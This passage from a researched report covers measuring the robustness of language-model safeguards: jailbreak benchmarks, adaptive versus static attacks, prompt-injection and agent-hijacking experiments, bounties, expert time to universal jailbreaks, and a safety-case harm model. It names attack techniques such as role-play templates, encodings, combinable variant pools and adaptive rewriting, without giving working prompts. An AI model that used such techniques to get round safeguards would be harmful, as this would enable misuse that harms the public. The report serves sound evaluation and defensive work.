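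Bits of security also measure the work the best known attack takes, so, like the time it takes to drill a safe, they are an upper limit on what an attacker needs. A better attack can lower that limit and change how fast the work grows with the size of the problem, *n*. Suppose the best known attack on an algorithm takes 2ⁿ operations, and someone finds another that takes *n* raised to the power log₂ *n*. For *n* = 1,000, the work falls from about 10³⁰¹ operations to about 10³⁰. Longer keys then help much less, since doubling *n* raises the work only to about 10³⁶.

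A security level in bits doesn't express how likely someone is to discover a better attack. But standard encryption algorithms are public, so once someone publishes a better attack, any cryptographer can work out how much it weakens the algorithm. Re-rating a smartcard, by contrast, requires confidential documents, laboratory time and the manufacturer's cooperation.

### Expiry, reassessment and retirement

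An end date limits how long an outdated certificate can mislead people. The BSI gives this reason for its five-year limit, and the EU scheme, EUCC, normally has the same limit. If an attack is equally likely to appear at any time during those five years, it will appear on average two and a half years before the certificate expires. With yearly reassessment, the average wait until the next reassessment is six months. The BSI recommends reassessment for anyone who needs up-to-date results, but leaves it to the manufacturer to apply and to users to decide how often they need it.

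An end date on a certificate helps only with attacks that evaluators know about. The EUCLEAK flaw went unnoticed for 14 years, even though Infineon renewed its certificates many times in that period. Products may also outlast their certificates. ENISA assumes that issuers normally replace a generation of cards after three to five years, but people may keep a car or a computer much longer.

The other approach is to act when someone reports a vulnerability. A manufacturer with a BSI certificate must tell the agency immediately, and the BSI can revoke the certificate. Under EUCC, the manufacturer should check whether the flaw applies to the product, whether anyone can exploit it, and how much attack potential that takes. Malacario, Persia and Di Pietro explain in *Enhancing Vulnerability Management in Cybersecurity Certification* how the outcome then depends on the certificate's grade. For example,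 a flaw that scores 17 points on the general Common Criteria scale counts as residual, and therefore acceptable, in a product certified at AVA_VAN.3, but the manufacturer of an AVA_VAN.4 product has to fix it. A list of attacks has no comparable rule for deciding which flaws matter.

This sorting takes work, because the manufacturer, the laboratory and the certification body must assess each published vulnerability that may affect a certified product. Malacario and colleagues, at Italy's national cybersecurity agency, count about 40,700 vulnerabilities published in 2024. They propose estimating attack potential automatically from CVSS, the severity score that most published vulnerabilities already have. CVSS includes some relevant facts, such as whether an attacker needs physical access and whether an easy exploit kit exists. But it was designed to measure severity, and has no direct equivalent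 for the price of equipment or the secrecy of design documents. The method seems better suited to deciding which flaws to examine first than which ones to accept.

A certificate covers one version of a product in one configuration, so a product with a security patch is formally no longer certified. The manufacturer may temporarily have to choose between a certified version with a known flaw and a corrected version without a certificate. EUCC has a procedure called assurance continuity for extending a certificate to a changed product, but Malacario and colleagues describe it as onerous.

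NIST also retires whole generations of certificates. Under its timetable for replacing FIPS 140-2, all remaining certificates under the old standard moved to a historical list in September 2026. Federal agencies should not buy modules on that list for new systems, but may keep existing ones after assessing the risk themselves. By retiring certificates together, NIST avoids having to examine each module for new attacks and gives vendors a reason to meet the newer requirements. But the date doesn't depend on how secure each module is, so a module with no known flaw lost its status at the same time as one that an attacker could already break.

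## Testing language models against a list of jailbreaks

Testers can check a language model against known jailbreaks much as a biometric laboratory checks a camera against a set of masks. They apply each attack to harmful requests and count how often the model gives dangerous help. Two organisations published large tests of this kind in 2026. MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, measured how much worse models behave under attack. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, used its list of attacks to estimate how much an attacker would have to pay.

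### The MLCommons benchmark

Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, tested eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They first gave each model 264 plainly worded harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 hazards such as violent crime, hate and indiscriminate weapons. To find these requests, MLCommons tried about 12,000 public prompts on 12 models and discarded any that fewer than two models had answered unsafely. Two reviewers then chose from the remaining prompts that the most models had handled safely. The chosen requests were clearly dangerous, but most models refused them, so there were refusals for the jailbreaks to overcome.

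MLCommons then rewrote the requests using twelve jailbreaks from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions. The attacks are static, and each consists of a single text message. An automated judge made up of several language models scored every response on whether it treats the harmful act as acceptable and whether it gives information that materially helps someone carry it out. The judge could not handle one of the attacks properly, so the results cover the other eleven.

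The main measure is the resilience gap:

*resilience gap = share of safe responses to plain requests − share of safe responses under attack*

Unsafe responses rose from 11.08 percent to 18.65 percent, an average gap of 7.57 percentage points. The gap was 19.8 points in an earlier version of the benchmark, but that version used different models, requests, attacks and judges, so the smaller gap is not evidence that models have improved.

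The attacks had the largest effect on the hazards that models otherwise refuse most reliably. The rate of unsafe responses rose from 1.56 to 16.67 percent for violent crime and from 3.65 to 17.85 percent for indiscriminate weapons. Role-play and ready-made templates produced unsafe responses 35.7 percent of the time, while encoded text and several other categories of attack did so 12 to 15 percent of the time.

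### Why some models scored better under attack

The three smaller models had an average gap of about 21 points. Three of the five larger ones (Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6) had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than to the plain requests. If all eight models count equally, the larger five must average about zero, so the overall figure of 7.57 is not typical of either group.

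Maple and colleagues offer several explanations for the negative gaps but cannot yet tell which is right. A model may give a harmless answer because it failed to decode a disguised request, though this seems less likely for large models than for small ones. The judge may also fail to decode a disguised answer and mark it as safe. Or the model may detect the typical form of a jailbreak and refuse any request in that form. That would be a real defence against the attacks on the list, but it might not work against a jailbreak that looks different.

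A gap of a few points in either direction may come from the judge's errors. MLCommons compared the judge with human reviewers on 859 responses and found that it passed 16.4 percent of the unsafe responses and flagged 37.9 percent of the safe ones. At those rates, the judge would have flagged at least 37.9 percent of responses in the main test even if all of them had been safe, but it flagged only 18.65 percent under attack. Its error rate for safe responses must therefore have been much lower in the main test, probably because the 859 responses included more borderline cases and fewer outright refusals. The error rates from the comparison therefore can't be used to correct the main results.

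*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) found that the scoring method can matter as much as the attack. In one experiment, researchers repeated harmful requests without changing them. This appeared to work 100 percent of the time when the check looked only for refusal phrases. The rate fell to 50 percent when a language model assessed the content of the answers, and to 42 percent when the researchers informally read the answers themselves.

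Versions of the same attack can differ in strength, so naming an attack doesn't determine how hard the test is. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) compared attacks on image classifiers by how close each came to the best result that any attack had achieved. The same attack scored 90.9 percent in one software library and 26 percent in another. A classifier might pass a test that uses the second version and fail one that uses the first, though a list would give both the same name.

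### Secret attacks

MLCommons publishes the categories of attack but keeps secret the prompts, templates and code, and the identity of the models that make up the judge. Publishing the attacks would help people misuse models, and developers could train their models to refuse those particular prompts without making them any safer against others. Authorised auditors can see the details under controlled conditions, but buyers have to trust that the list is good, as they do with the smartcard catalogues.

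Keeping the prompts secret also limits which models MLCommons can test. It chose open-weight models partly because it can control what happens to the prompts, whereas a company that runs its own model could keep any prompt it receives. The company's terms of service may also prohibit attacks. The first results therefore leave out the leading closed models, which many people use and whose developers can add filters and account monitoring.

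### FAR.AI's Minimal Standard

FAR.AI tested closed models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) also uses a list, but its entries are parts that testers can combine. The list has 67 techniques, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums. Of these, 23 carry the harmful request, 21 are optional additions such as a persona for the model, 17 change the form of the text, and 6 are follow-up messages. Switching the 21 additions on or off gives about two million combinations, and including the other parts brings the total to more than 100 million valid variants.

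FAR.AI could run only a tiny fraction of the jailbreak variants. It drew 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to test them) put together another 500. It tested them on four developers' flagship models in July 2026, using 72 harmful requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, and explosive threats, and cyberattacks.

FAR.AI first tested each variant on eight requests per domain. If the variant worked on at least half of them, FAR.AI tested it on 24 new ones, and if it worked on at least half of those, on the full 72. A variant that worked on at least 75 percent of the 72 counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain.

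| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert variants | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

The two weaker models were more resistant in biology, where the random search found no universal jailbreak for either of them. Both providers' systems blocked most of the plainly worded biology requests before the model started to answer.

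FAR.AI may have undercounted universal jailbreaks. Its automated judge rarely flagged a harmless response, but it missed 23.6 percent of the successful jailbreaks in a sample that people had checked. If it missed them at that rate throughout, a method that worked on 90 percent of requests would appear to work on about 69 percent, below the 75 percent needed to count as universal. Only methods that worked on almost every request would reliably reach that threshold.

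### Putting a price on a jailbreak

The $58 and $278 are simple averages. FAR.AI divided its spending on each model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found, so the random search must have cost about $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini. But an attacker needs only one jailbreak and can stop after finding it. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated the expected cost of finding the first:

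*expected cost = price per attempt × attempts per variant × variants tried per success × redundancy factor*

The price per attempt is what the provider charges for input and output text. The number of attempts per variant depends on how the attacker searches. A sensible attacker tries each variant on eight requests and continues only if it works on at least half. Confirming that a variant is universal takes 103 attempts, including the first eight, which gives the attacker an 80 percent chance of accepting a variant that works 85 percent of the time and a 5 percent chance of accepting one that works 75 percent of the time. If a share *s* of the variants survives the first eight attempts, the average is 8 + 95*s* attempts per variant.

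The redundancy factor is 1 if the successful variants are all different and rises if many of them are versions of the same trick. Ten versions of one trick give an attacker fewer separate chances than ten unrelated tricks, so the estimate goes up.

Suppose an attempt costs five cents, one variant in ten survives the first eight attempts, one in 50 is universal, and the redundancy factor is 2. The attacker makes an average of 17.5 attempts on each of 50 variants, for a total of 875 attempts costing about $44. The redundancy factor doubles this to about $88.

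Excluding biology, the estimates from FAR.AI's data ranged from $102 to $206 for Grok and from $307 to $581 for Gemini. They depend considerably on the assumed method. For cyberattacks with Grok, the expected cost is $206, but an attacker who skips the eight-request check would pay $954. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), uses the simple average and gives $24 for the same model and domain. The models rank in the same order under all these methods, so the ranking is more trustworthy than any dollar figure.

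The prices also cover only the provider's fees for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit. They exclude the time people spent building it. On the smartcard scale, evaluators would score much of that work as part of identification.

### When the search finds nothing

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so it could not divide by the number of successes. It instead used the rule of three, which also works for spoofing tests with no successes. If none of 1,000 random variants works, one can be 95 percent confident that at most about 3 in 1,000 of all the variants in the pool work. Someone drawing at random would then need to try at least 333 variants on average to find one that works. Timm and colleagues put the resulting lower bound on the cost at about $14,200.

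This bound mostly reflects the size of the search. FAR.AI reports the same $14,200 for every model and domain in which it found nothing. If it had run ten times as many random variants and still found nothing, the bound would have been about ten times higher, although the models would have been no stronger.

The bound also applies only to the average cost, and a lucky attacker may spend less. If 3 in 1,000 variants work, an attacker who spends 30 percent of the average has about a one in four chance of finding one that works.

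The larger limitation is that the lower bound applies only to attackers who draw at random from this pool of 67 techniques. FAR.AI needs this assumption because, as with safes, failed attacks can't show how much effort the easiest successful attack would take. A real attacker may know a technique outside the pool.

### What expertise changed

Comparing the numbers of universal jailbreaks understates the effect of expertise, because the expert pool was half the size of the random one. For Grok, 6.3 percent of the random variants and 77 percent of the expert ones were universal jailbreaks, a twelvefold difference. For Gemini, the shares were 1.8 and 46.2 percent, a difference of about 26 times. The cost per jailbreak would probably fall by a smaller factor, because more variants would go on to the expensive later rounds and the expert would have to be paid.

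Expert guidance raised the average attack success rate for every model but produced no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The red-teamer had not tailored the variants to any particular model. The improvement came from knowing which techniques tend to work and leaving out the others. The expert and random pools did best in the same domains, and Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert exploited the same weaknesses as the random search, only more effectively.

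A single price therefore doesn't show how skilled the attacker is. The $58 is for an attacker who has the toolkit but doesn't know which parts of it work. FAR.AI's results for skilled attackers come from one person, and another expert might have done better or worse.

### A floor, and what it leaves out

FAR.AI calls its test a minimal standard and says that passing it does not certify a model as secure. A pass shows only that 1,500 particular jailbreak variants didn't work. A failure is more informative, because it means someone can jailbreak the model by combining mostly public techniques that other developers already block. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the models they buy to pass at least this test, which seems reasonable as long as buyers don't treat a pass as proof of security.

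The standard also leaves out adaptive attacks. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's Adam Gleave acknowledged that the test is deliberately not the hardest possible. An adaptive search has to query the model repeatedly, so running one for every variant and request would have been too expensive. A real attacker may need only a handful of answers, so an adaptive attack would cost them much less than it would cost the tester.

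Allowing more kinds of attack can lower the minimum cost but can't raise it. For Grok, about $58 is enough for someone with the toolkit, and adaptive attacks might cost even less. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, an adaptive attacker might pay far less than $14,000 or far more. Timm and colleagues note that adaptive methods can be especially effective against the best-defended models, where static attacks stop making progress. The price is therefore least informative for the models that passed.

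### Static and adaptive results side by side

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) showed how misleading results from a fixed list of attacks can be. They examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as an email. Developers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. Nasr and colleagues attacked each defence with the method they thought most likely to break it. Most of their methods were automated loops that propose an attack, score the response and build on whatever works best. They also held an online competition with more than 500 participants.

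Most of the defences failed more than 90 percent of the time. The attack success rate against one of them, MetaSecAlign, which trains a model to resist injected instructions, rose from 2 percent with static attacks to 96 percent with adaptive ones. The most resistant filter, PIGuard, still failed 71 percent of the time. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69 percent, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them.

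Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence works at all, so their results don't show what resources an attack needs. They also tested each defence mostly by itself, whereas the leading developers combine several.

Another group tested some of the same defences on a small model. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports low success rates for static attacks against PIGuard, MetaSecAlign and a third defence, and rates of up to 50 percent for adaptive attacks. But the researchers used 420 cases for the static attacks and only 40 for the adaptive ones. They chose those 40 because the model was vulnerable to them, so the true difference may be smaller.

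The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, found a similar difference with a commercial model. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025) describes experiments in which an AI agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out office tasks while attackers tried to hijack it through the data it read. The best existing attack succeeded 11 percent of the time. Red-teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model on one set of tasks and tested them on other tasks, where the best new attack succeeded 81 percent of the time. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings.

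CAISI also tried attacks on five harmful tasks 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57 percent with one try to 80 percent with 25. If each try had a 57 percent chance of success on every task, at least one of 25 tries would almost always have succeeded. Some tasks must have been much harder than others, so an average over a list is a poor measure of how much an attacker gains by persisting.

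Newer models resist static attacks much better, but the difference between static and adaptive attacks remains. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) attacked Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 with 7,826 harmful requests. The static attacks disguised requests in fixed ways, such as codes and role-play. In the strongest adaptive attack, another language model rewrote each request in response to refusals. Franco counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models agreed that it was.

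| Target and source | Success of static attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| MetaSecAlign (Nasr and colleagues) | 2% | 96% |
| Agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet (CAISI) | 11% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Franco) | 0.17% | 8.52% |
| Claude Fable 5 (Franco) | 0.04% | 5.02% |

The last two rows somewhat exaggerate the difference between the static and adaptive attacks. Franco tried six disguises on every request and counted each as a separate attempt, but counted a whole adaptive search as one attempt. The static attacks succeeded 17 times against Claude Fable 5. Even if each success involved a different request, they broke 0.2 percent of the requests, compared with 5 percent for the adaptive attack. On this fairer comparison, the adaptive attack succeeded about 23 times as often, rather than 125 times.

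Claude Fable 5 gave harmful answers in Franco's test and passed FAR.AI's, but the two tests measured different things. FAR.AI looked for a single method that works on most requests in a few very dangerous domains. Franco counted individual answers across a much wider range of harms and let the attacker rewrite each request separately. A model can fail on 5 percent of such requests without having a universal jailbreak. The successful adaptive attacks usually needed only one or two rewrites, so adapting to a model need not take much effort if the attacker wants only one answer.

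Attackers can also reuse some jailbreaks on other models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. They succeeded at least once against every model. Attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on the weaker ones, but not the other way round. A list of attacks that broke weaker models may therefore be too easy a test for more robust ones.

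### Is a complete defence possible?

No list can include every jailbreak. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) goes further and argues that no finite set of guardrails (safeguards that block forbidden prompts) can stop every jailbreak. The argument adapts Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem that any finite set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unproved.

The argument starts from the observation that there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because anyone can make a forbidden prompt longer by adding harmless words. Now choose a large number *n* and consider this statement about a forbidden prompt *x*:

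*every program that outputs x is longer than n bits.*

There are only finitely many programs of *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so there are infinitely many forbidden prompts that no such program outputs. Suppose a checker could verify a proof of this for at least one of them. Someone could then write a program that searches all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, and outputs the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof. This program needs about log₂ *n* bits to store *n*, plus a fixed amount of code, so it is shorter than *n* bits if *n* is large enough. It would then output a prompt that no program of that length can output, which is a contradiction. So there are true statements about forbidden prompts that the checker can never verify.

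Vassilev concludes that some jailbreaks will evade any set of guardrails, but this doesn't follow from the proof. The statement shown to be unverifiable is about the length of the programs that output a prompt, whereas a guardrail has to decide whether the prompt is forbidden. A guardrail that blocks every prompt is finite and stops every jailbreak, although it also makes the model useless. To rule out such guardrails, the proof would at least have to include the requirement that harmless prompts get through, and it doesn't.

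The conclusion may still be right in practice. Vassilev also argues less formally that language offers endless ways to hide a harmful intention from a finite set of rules, and the experiments with adaptive attacks support this. Real models accept only prompts of limited length, so the number of possible prompts is finite, but there are far too many to test.

A list certificate covers only the attacks on the list, so even a complete proof about guardrails would not carry over directly to test lists. Nobody should take the certificate as a guarantee against other attacks, because a developer could build a filter that blocks exactly the prompts on any finite list. The model would then get a perfect score and remain open to every other jailbreak.

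MLCommons makes this kind of cheating harder by keeping its prompts secret, and FAR.AI does so by drawing variants from a very large pool. A random sample also supports a somewhat broader claim than a fixed list, because testers can use it to estimate an upper limit on the share of the whole pool that could work.

### The cost of a bypass

Vassilev's argument does not address how difficult a model is to jailbreak. It applies equally to a model that anyone can jailbreak in a minute and to one that an intelligence service would need a year to jailbreak. A model could therefore meet an attacker grade even if some jailbreak always exists.

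Vassilev's own goal is of this kind. In a June 2026 NIST announcement, Vassilev says developers should aim for a state where "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources". To get there, red teams would keep looking for new jailbreaks, developers would keep updating the guardrails to block them, and organisations would prepare to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. The proof contains no method for finding a jailbreak, and one that worked before an update may fail afterwards.

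Checking whether a developer has reached this goal requires measuring what it costs adaptive attackers to find a jailbreak, which neither MLCommons nor FAR.AI has done. Attackers can also share what they find. If a universal jailbreak costs $20,000 to find, few individuals will pay for it, but one well-funded group could pay and post the method online. Everyone else could then use it almost for free until the developer blocks it. Finding a jailbreak therefore has to cost more than the richest attacker who might publish it can afford, unless the developer can detect and block copies quickly.

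## Measuring model safeguards by the effort needed to defeat them

The direct way to measure how much effort a jailbreak takes is to have skilled people look for one, by any method they like, and record how long they take. Before they start, someone has to choose a harmful goal, decide what skill, access and budget the testers should have, and define success. The same safeguards may appear to hold for minutes or for hours, depending on these choices.

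### Choices that change the result

The effort needed to defeat a safeguard depends on the attacker's goal, because developers don't defend all subjects equally. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), jailbreaking a model is often much easier for other purposes than for biological misuse. Defenses differ partly because some monitoring models check for only one kind of danger, and because subjects with few harmless uses are easier to block.

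Access can matter even more. With an open-weight model, an attacker can remove the refusal training and switch off the filters with little effort, and the developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded.

A person may know a lot about computer intrusion but little about manipulating language models, or the reverse. Anthropic separates these two kinds of skill in a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, and anyone who writes "expert" into a standard for AI safeguards needs to specify which kind they mean.

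The budget may consist of people's time or computing, and one doesn't convert easily into the other. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company used over 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks, equivalent to about 80 chips running for a year. The best attack solved 10 percent of the tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark at first, and none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. Outside experts still found universal jailbreaks, often within hours, so the size of OpenAI's search doesn't show how hard a jailbreak is to find.

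The definition of a successful attack has perhaps the largest effect on the measured effort. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute counts only methods that keep producing accurate, harmful information over many interactions, and ignores cases where a model says one toxic thing. OpenAI also concentrates on universal jailbreaks, because a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. An attacker who needs a new jailbreak for each exchange will have to work much harder.

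Testers also need a way to know when they have succeeded. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes three options. In the most realistic one, testers don't know the right answers and receive a heavy penalty for each wrong one they submit, just as a real attacker would lose time by following bad instructions. In the second, they can submit answers without penalty, at most once every five minutes. In the third, they know the answers in advance, so they can see where the model is wrong and question it further on that point. The third is the easiest for testers, so they will probably report needing fewer hours to defeat the same safeguards.

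A public dispute about Claude Fable 5 was partly about what counts as a successful jailbreak. A researcher claimed to have jailbroken the model. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs didn't come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general information already available in public sources. Whether those other outputs count as a jailbreak may depend on whether success means getting any answer the model should have refused or only one that helps an attacker.

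### Expert time to a universal jailbreak

The UK AI Security Institute has published the clearest figures on how long experts take to defeat safeguards. By late 2025 it had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it had tested. It compared two unnamed leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. In 2026, OpenAI reported the Institute's results for two more models.

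| System | Harmful goal | Expert time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed system | Biological misuse | 10 minutes | Testers used a publicly known weakness |
| Unnamed system released six months later | Biological misuse | over 7 hours | Testers had to develop a new universal jailbreak |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | Cyberattacks | 6 hours | One jailbreak worked on every harmful request OpenAI supplied |
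| GPT-5.6 (July 2026) | Cyberattacks | often within hours | Testers found universal jailbreaks in every round |

The times in the table don't show whether safeguards became stronger or weaker between 2025 and 2026, because the lower half covers a different goal and the GPT-5.6 testers had inside information about the safeguards. The first two rows do suggest rapid progress, since the second system took about 40 times as long to defeat as the first. The UK AI Security Institute credits additional layers of safeguards and faster repair of known jailbreaks, but it found much less progress outside biology and at some other companies.

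In the same month, FAR.AI searched for a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol and found none. But the Institute's experts could adapt to the model and see how its filters reacted. OpenAI had also worked to block the specific jailbreaks the experts had reported by the time it released the model, though the Institute expects further testing to find similar ones. Neither result is wrong, but a buyer who saw only FAR.AI's would greatly overestimate how well the model withstands skilled attackers.

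OpenAI reports that its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, refuses 91.5 percent of requests in the company's set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement against a list of attacks, but a refusal rate cannot be converted into expert hours.

The hours needed to defeat a model's safeguards can fall when testers get better tools, even if the model doesn't change. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

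### How much one test can show

The Institute compared the two unnamed systems using only one test of each, which is weak evidence. If an expert has the same chance of success in every hour of searching, the time to success varies widely by luck alone. A single result of seven hours would then be compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true average of about 2 to 275 hours.

The comparison is uncertain too. On the same assumption, if two systems are equally hard to jailbreak, the probability that the first takes at least *k* times as long as the second is

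*1/(k + 1).*

For *k* = 40 this is 1/41, or 2.4 percent. Counting both directions, two equally strong systems would differ by a factor of 40 or more about one time in 20. How the testers succeeded is better evidence of progress than the ratio, because they broke one system through a publicly known weakness but needed a new method for the other.

A few testers also can't represent everyone who will attack a released model. If one expert would need 100 hours on average, the first of 50 equally good experts working independently would succeed after about two hours. Real attackers aren't fully independent, because they read the same forums and try the same tricks, so the first success would probably take longer than two hours, but it would still come well before 100.

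Differences in skill make an average even less informative. If nine testers take 100 hours each and a tenth takes two, the average is about 90 hours. But if a real attacker as good as the tenth publishes the method, less skilled attackers no longer need to find it themselves. A report on expert time should therefore include each tester's result as well as the average. Clymer and colleagues keep a separate curve for each tester, showing how many harmful requests that person has got answered after a given time.

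Testers may also lack motivation. An employee who owns shares in the developer has a reason not to find a jailbreak that would delay a release. Clymer and colleagues recommend hiring contractors with a record of evading safeguards, paying them a bonus for success, giving them no shares, and dropping those who do much worse than the others. They also recommend that the developer train the model on the testers' attacks only through the repair process it will use after release, because otherwise the model might learn to resist these testers but not other attackers.

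### Bounties

A developer can recruit more testers by offering a public reward. Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026) gives the terms of OpenAI's biology bounty for GPT-5.5. OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first prompt that would get the model to answer all five of its safety questions, starting from a new chat and without triggering moderation. Participants had to apply and have relevant experience. They could test the model from 28 April to 27 July 2026, but only in Codex Desktop, OpenAI's coding application.

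These terms exclude some universal jailbreaks that matter for safety. A criminal would accept a method that takes several messages or needs a small adjustment for each question. Someone could therefore find a dangerous method and not win the main prize, though OpenAI also offered smaller awards for partial success.

As with Schechter's standing reward, an unclaimed prize is weaker evidence that an attack is expensive when participants expect to earn little from trying. Someone who expects to need 200 hours and sees a one-in-ten chance of being first can expect to earn only $12.50 an hour from a $25,000 prize. Many skilled people would do something else, even though the hours needed for a jailbreak would cost less than $25,000 at ordinary wages.

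Anthropic has also run bounties, including one in which participants could submit answers without penalty. A 2025 paper on its filters reports thousands of hours of red-teaming in total. Clymer and colleagues count this work among the large exercises that advanced the field but are hard to connect to decisions about releasing a model. One difficulty is that the total combines many people's hours. A hundred people who each spend 30 hours trying familiar tricks haven't done the same work as one expert who spends 3,000 hours building on earlier failures.

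Anthropic opened a programme for Claude Fable 5 on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks. Some rewards come from third parties such as 0DIN, which runs a bounty programme for generative AI. 0DIN says it already had eleven Fable 5 jailbreaks when one found by another researcher made headlines. It is hard to judge security from such a count unless the jailbreaks are also rated by how much they help an attacker.

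OpenAI also paid for closed testing, in which four private red-teaming organisations attacked GPT-5.6 for more than a month from 3 June 2026. OpenAI says it dealt with all their findings before release. This shows buyers that OpenAI repaired the weaknesses those teams found, but not how long it would take to find another.

### From hours to successful attackers

A safeguard that takes seven hours to defeat might discourage a bored teenager but not someone willing to spend a year on an attack. Clymer and colleagues address this with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In their hypothetical example, a developer wants to show that an AI assistant adds no more than a fixed amount of expected harm each year.

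They consider novices with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. Experts on the threat estimate how many attempts occur each year (*a*), how much damage a success does (*D*), and how long attackers are willing to keep trying. They also estimate the chance of success after a given time, both without the assistant and with a version that has no safeguards. The added harm is then:

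*U = a × D × (average chance of success with the safeguarded assistant − average chance without any assistant)*

The averages run over the different lengths of time that attackers are willing to invest. (The published formula for the case without an assistant uses the curve for the unsafeguarded assistant, evidently a misprint.)

The red team supplies the missing curve. Let *Q* be the number of useful requests an attacker makes per day, and *E(r)* the time needed to evade the safeguards for *r* requests. If *p* is the chance of success after a given time, then:

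*p with safeguards, after r/Q + E(r) days = p without safeguards, after r/Q days*

An attacker who has to get around safeguards makes the same progress as before but needs *E(r)* extra days.

In this example with invented numbers, attackers make 100 attempts a year, each lasting 80 days. Each day adds 0.02 percentage points to the chance of success without an assistant, and 0.08 points with an unsafeguarded one. Without safeguards, an attacker makes one useful request per day. The red team finds that safeguards add a day to each request, so an attacker completes only 40 requests in 80 days, and the chance of success is 40 × 0.08 = 3.2 percent.

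| Invented scenario | Chance of success per attempt | Successes per year | Added by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 1.6% | 1.6 | – |
| Assistant without safeguards | 6.4% | 6.4 | 4.8 |
| Safeguards cost one day per request | 3.2% | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| Safeguards cost half a day per request | 4.3% | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| Each attacker needs five days to find a universal jailbreak | 6.0% | 6.0 | 4.4 |
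| Someone has published a universal jailbreak | 6.4% | 6.4 | 4.8 |

If each success does $10 million of damage, the safeguards in the third row reduce the added harm from $48 million to $16 million a year. A developer with a limit of $20 million a year could release the assistant. But if the red team overestimated the effort by a factor of two, the true effort is half a day per request and the added harm is about $27 million a year, which exceeds the limit.

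The fifth row shows why the total time to a first jailbreak is a poor summary. A safeguard that attackers need five days to defeat, but only once, can take less total work to defeat than one that needs a day of work for every request. The red team therefore needs to keep going after its first success and record how long the next jailbreaks take.

The equations also give odd results when safeguards are very strong. If safeguards added four days to each request, an attacker would get through 16 requests and have a 1.3 percent chance of success, which is lower than without any assistant. The formula would then give a negative value for added harm, as if the assistant prevented attacks. A sensible attacker would stop using the assistant, so the added harm should not fall below zero.

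### What the safety case assumes

Clymer and colleagues say that some of their assumptions are false, but a developer can choose all of them cautiously. For example, they assume a fixed number of attempts per year, each independent of the others. But an easy jailbreak might attract people who would not otherwise have tried, and a successful attacker might help the next one. They also assume that attackers make the same requests in the same order with or without safeguards.

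The red team's hours are only one input to the model, and probably the best supported. Most of the others come from surveys of experts. In the example, doubling the number of attempts doubles the added harm, however carefully the testers recorded their time. Clymer and colleagues call this a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters", though they think an uncertain model usually helps more than none. To use it, the developer at least has to state which attackers it has in mind and how much they would have to accomplish.

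The method works best for slow attacks. If a person can do great damage with a few answers, the developer has no time to react, and Clymer and colleagues don't resolve this case. They also concede that choosing a representative set of requests is hard when there are many ways to cause the same kind of harm, so they suggest testing requests that are especially easy to get past the safeguards. If testers can't get those answered, they probably can't get the others answered either.

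### Bans, repairs and copied jailbreaks

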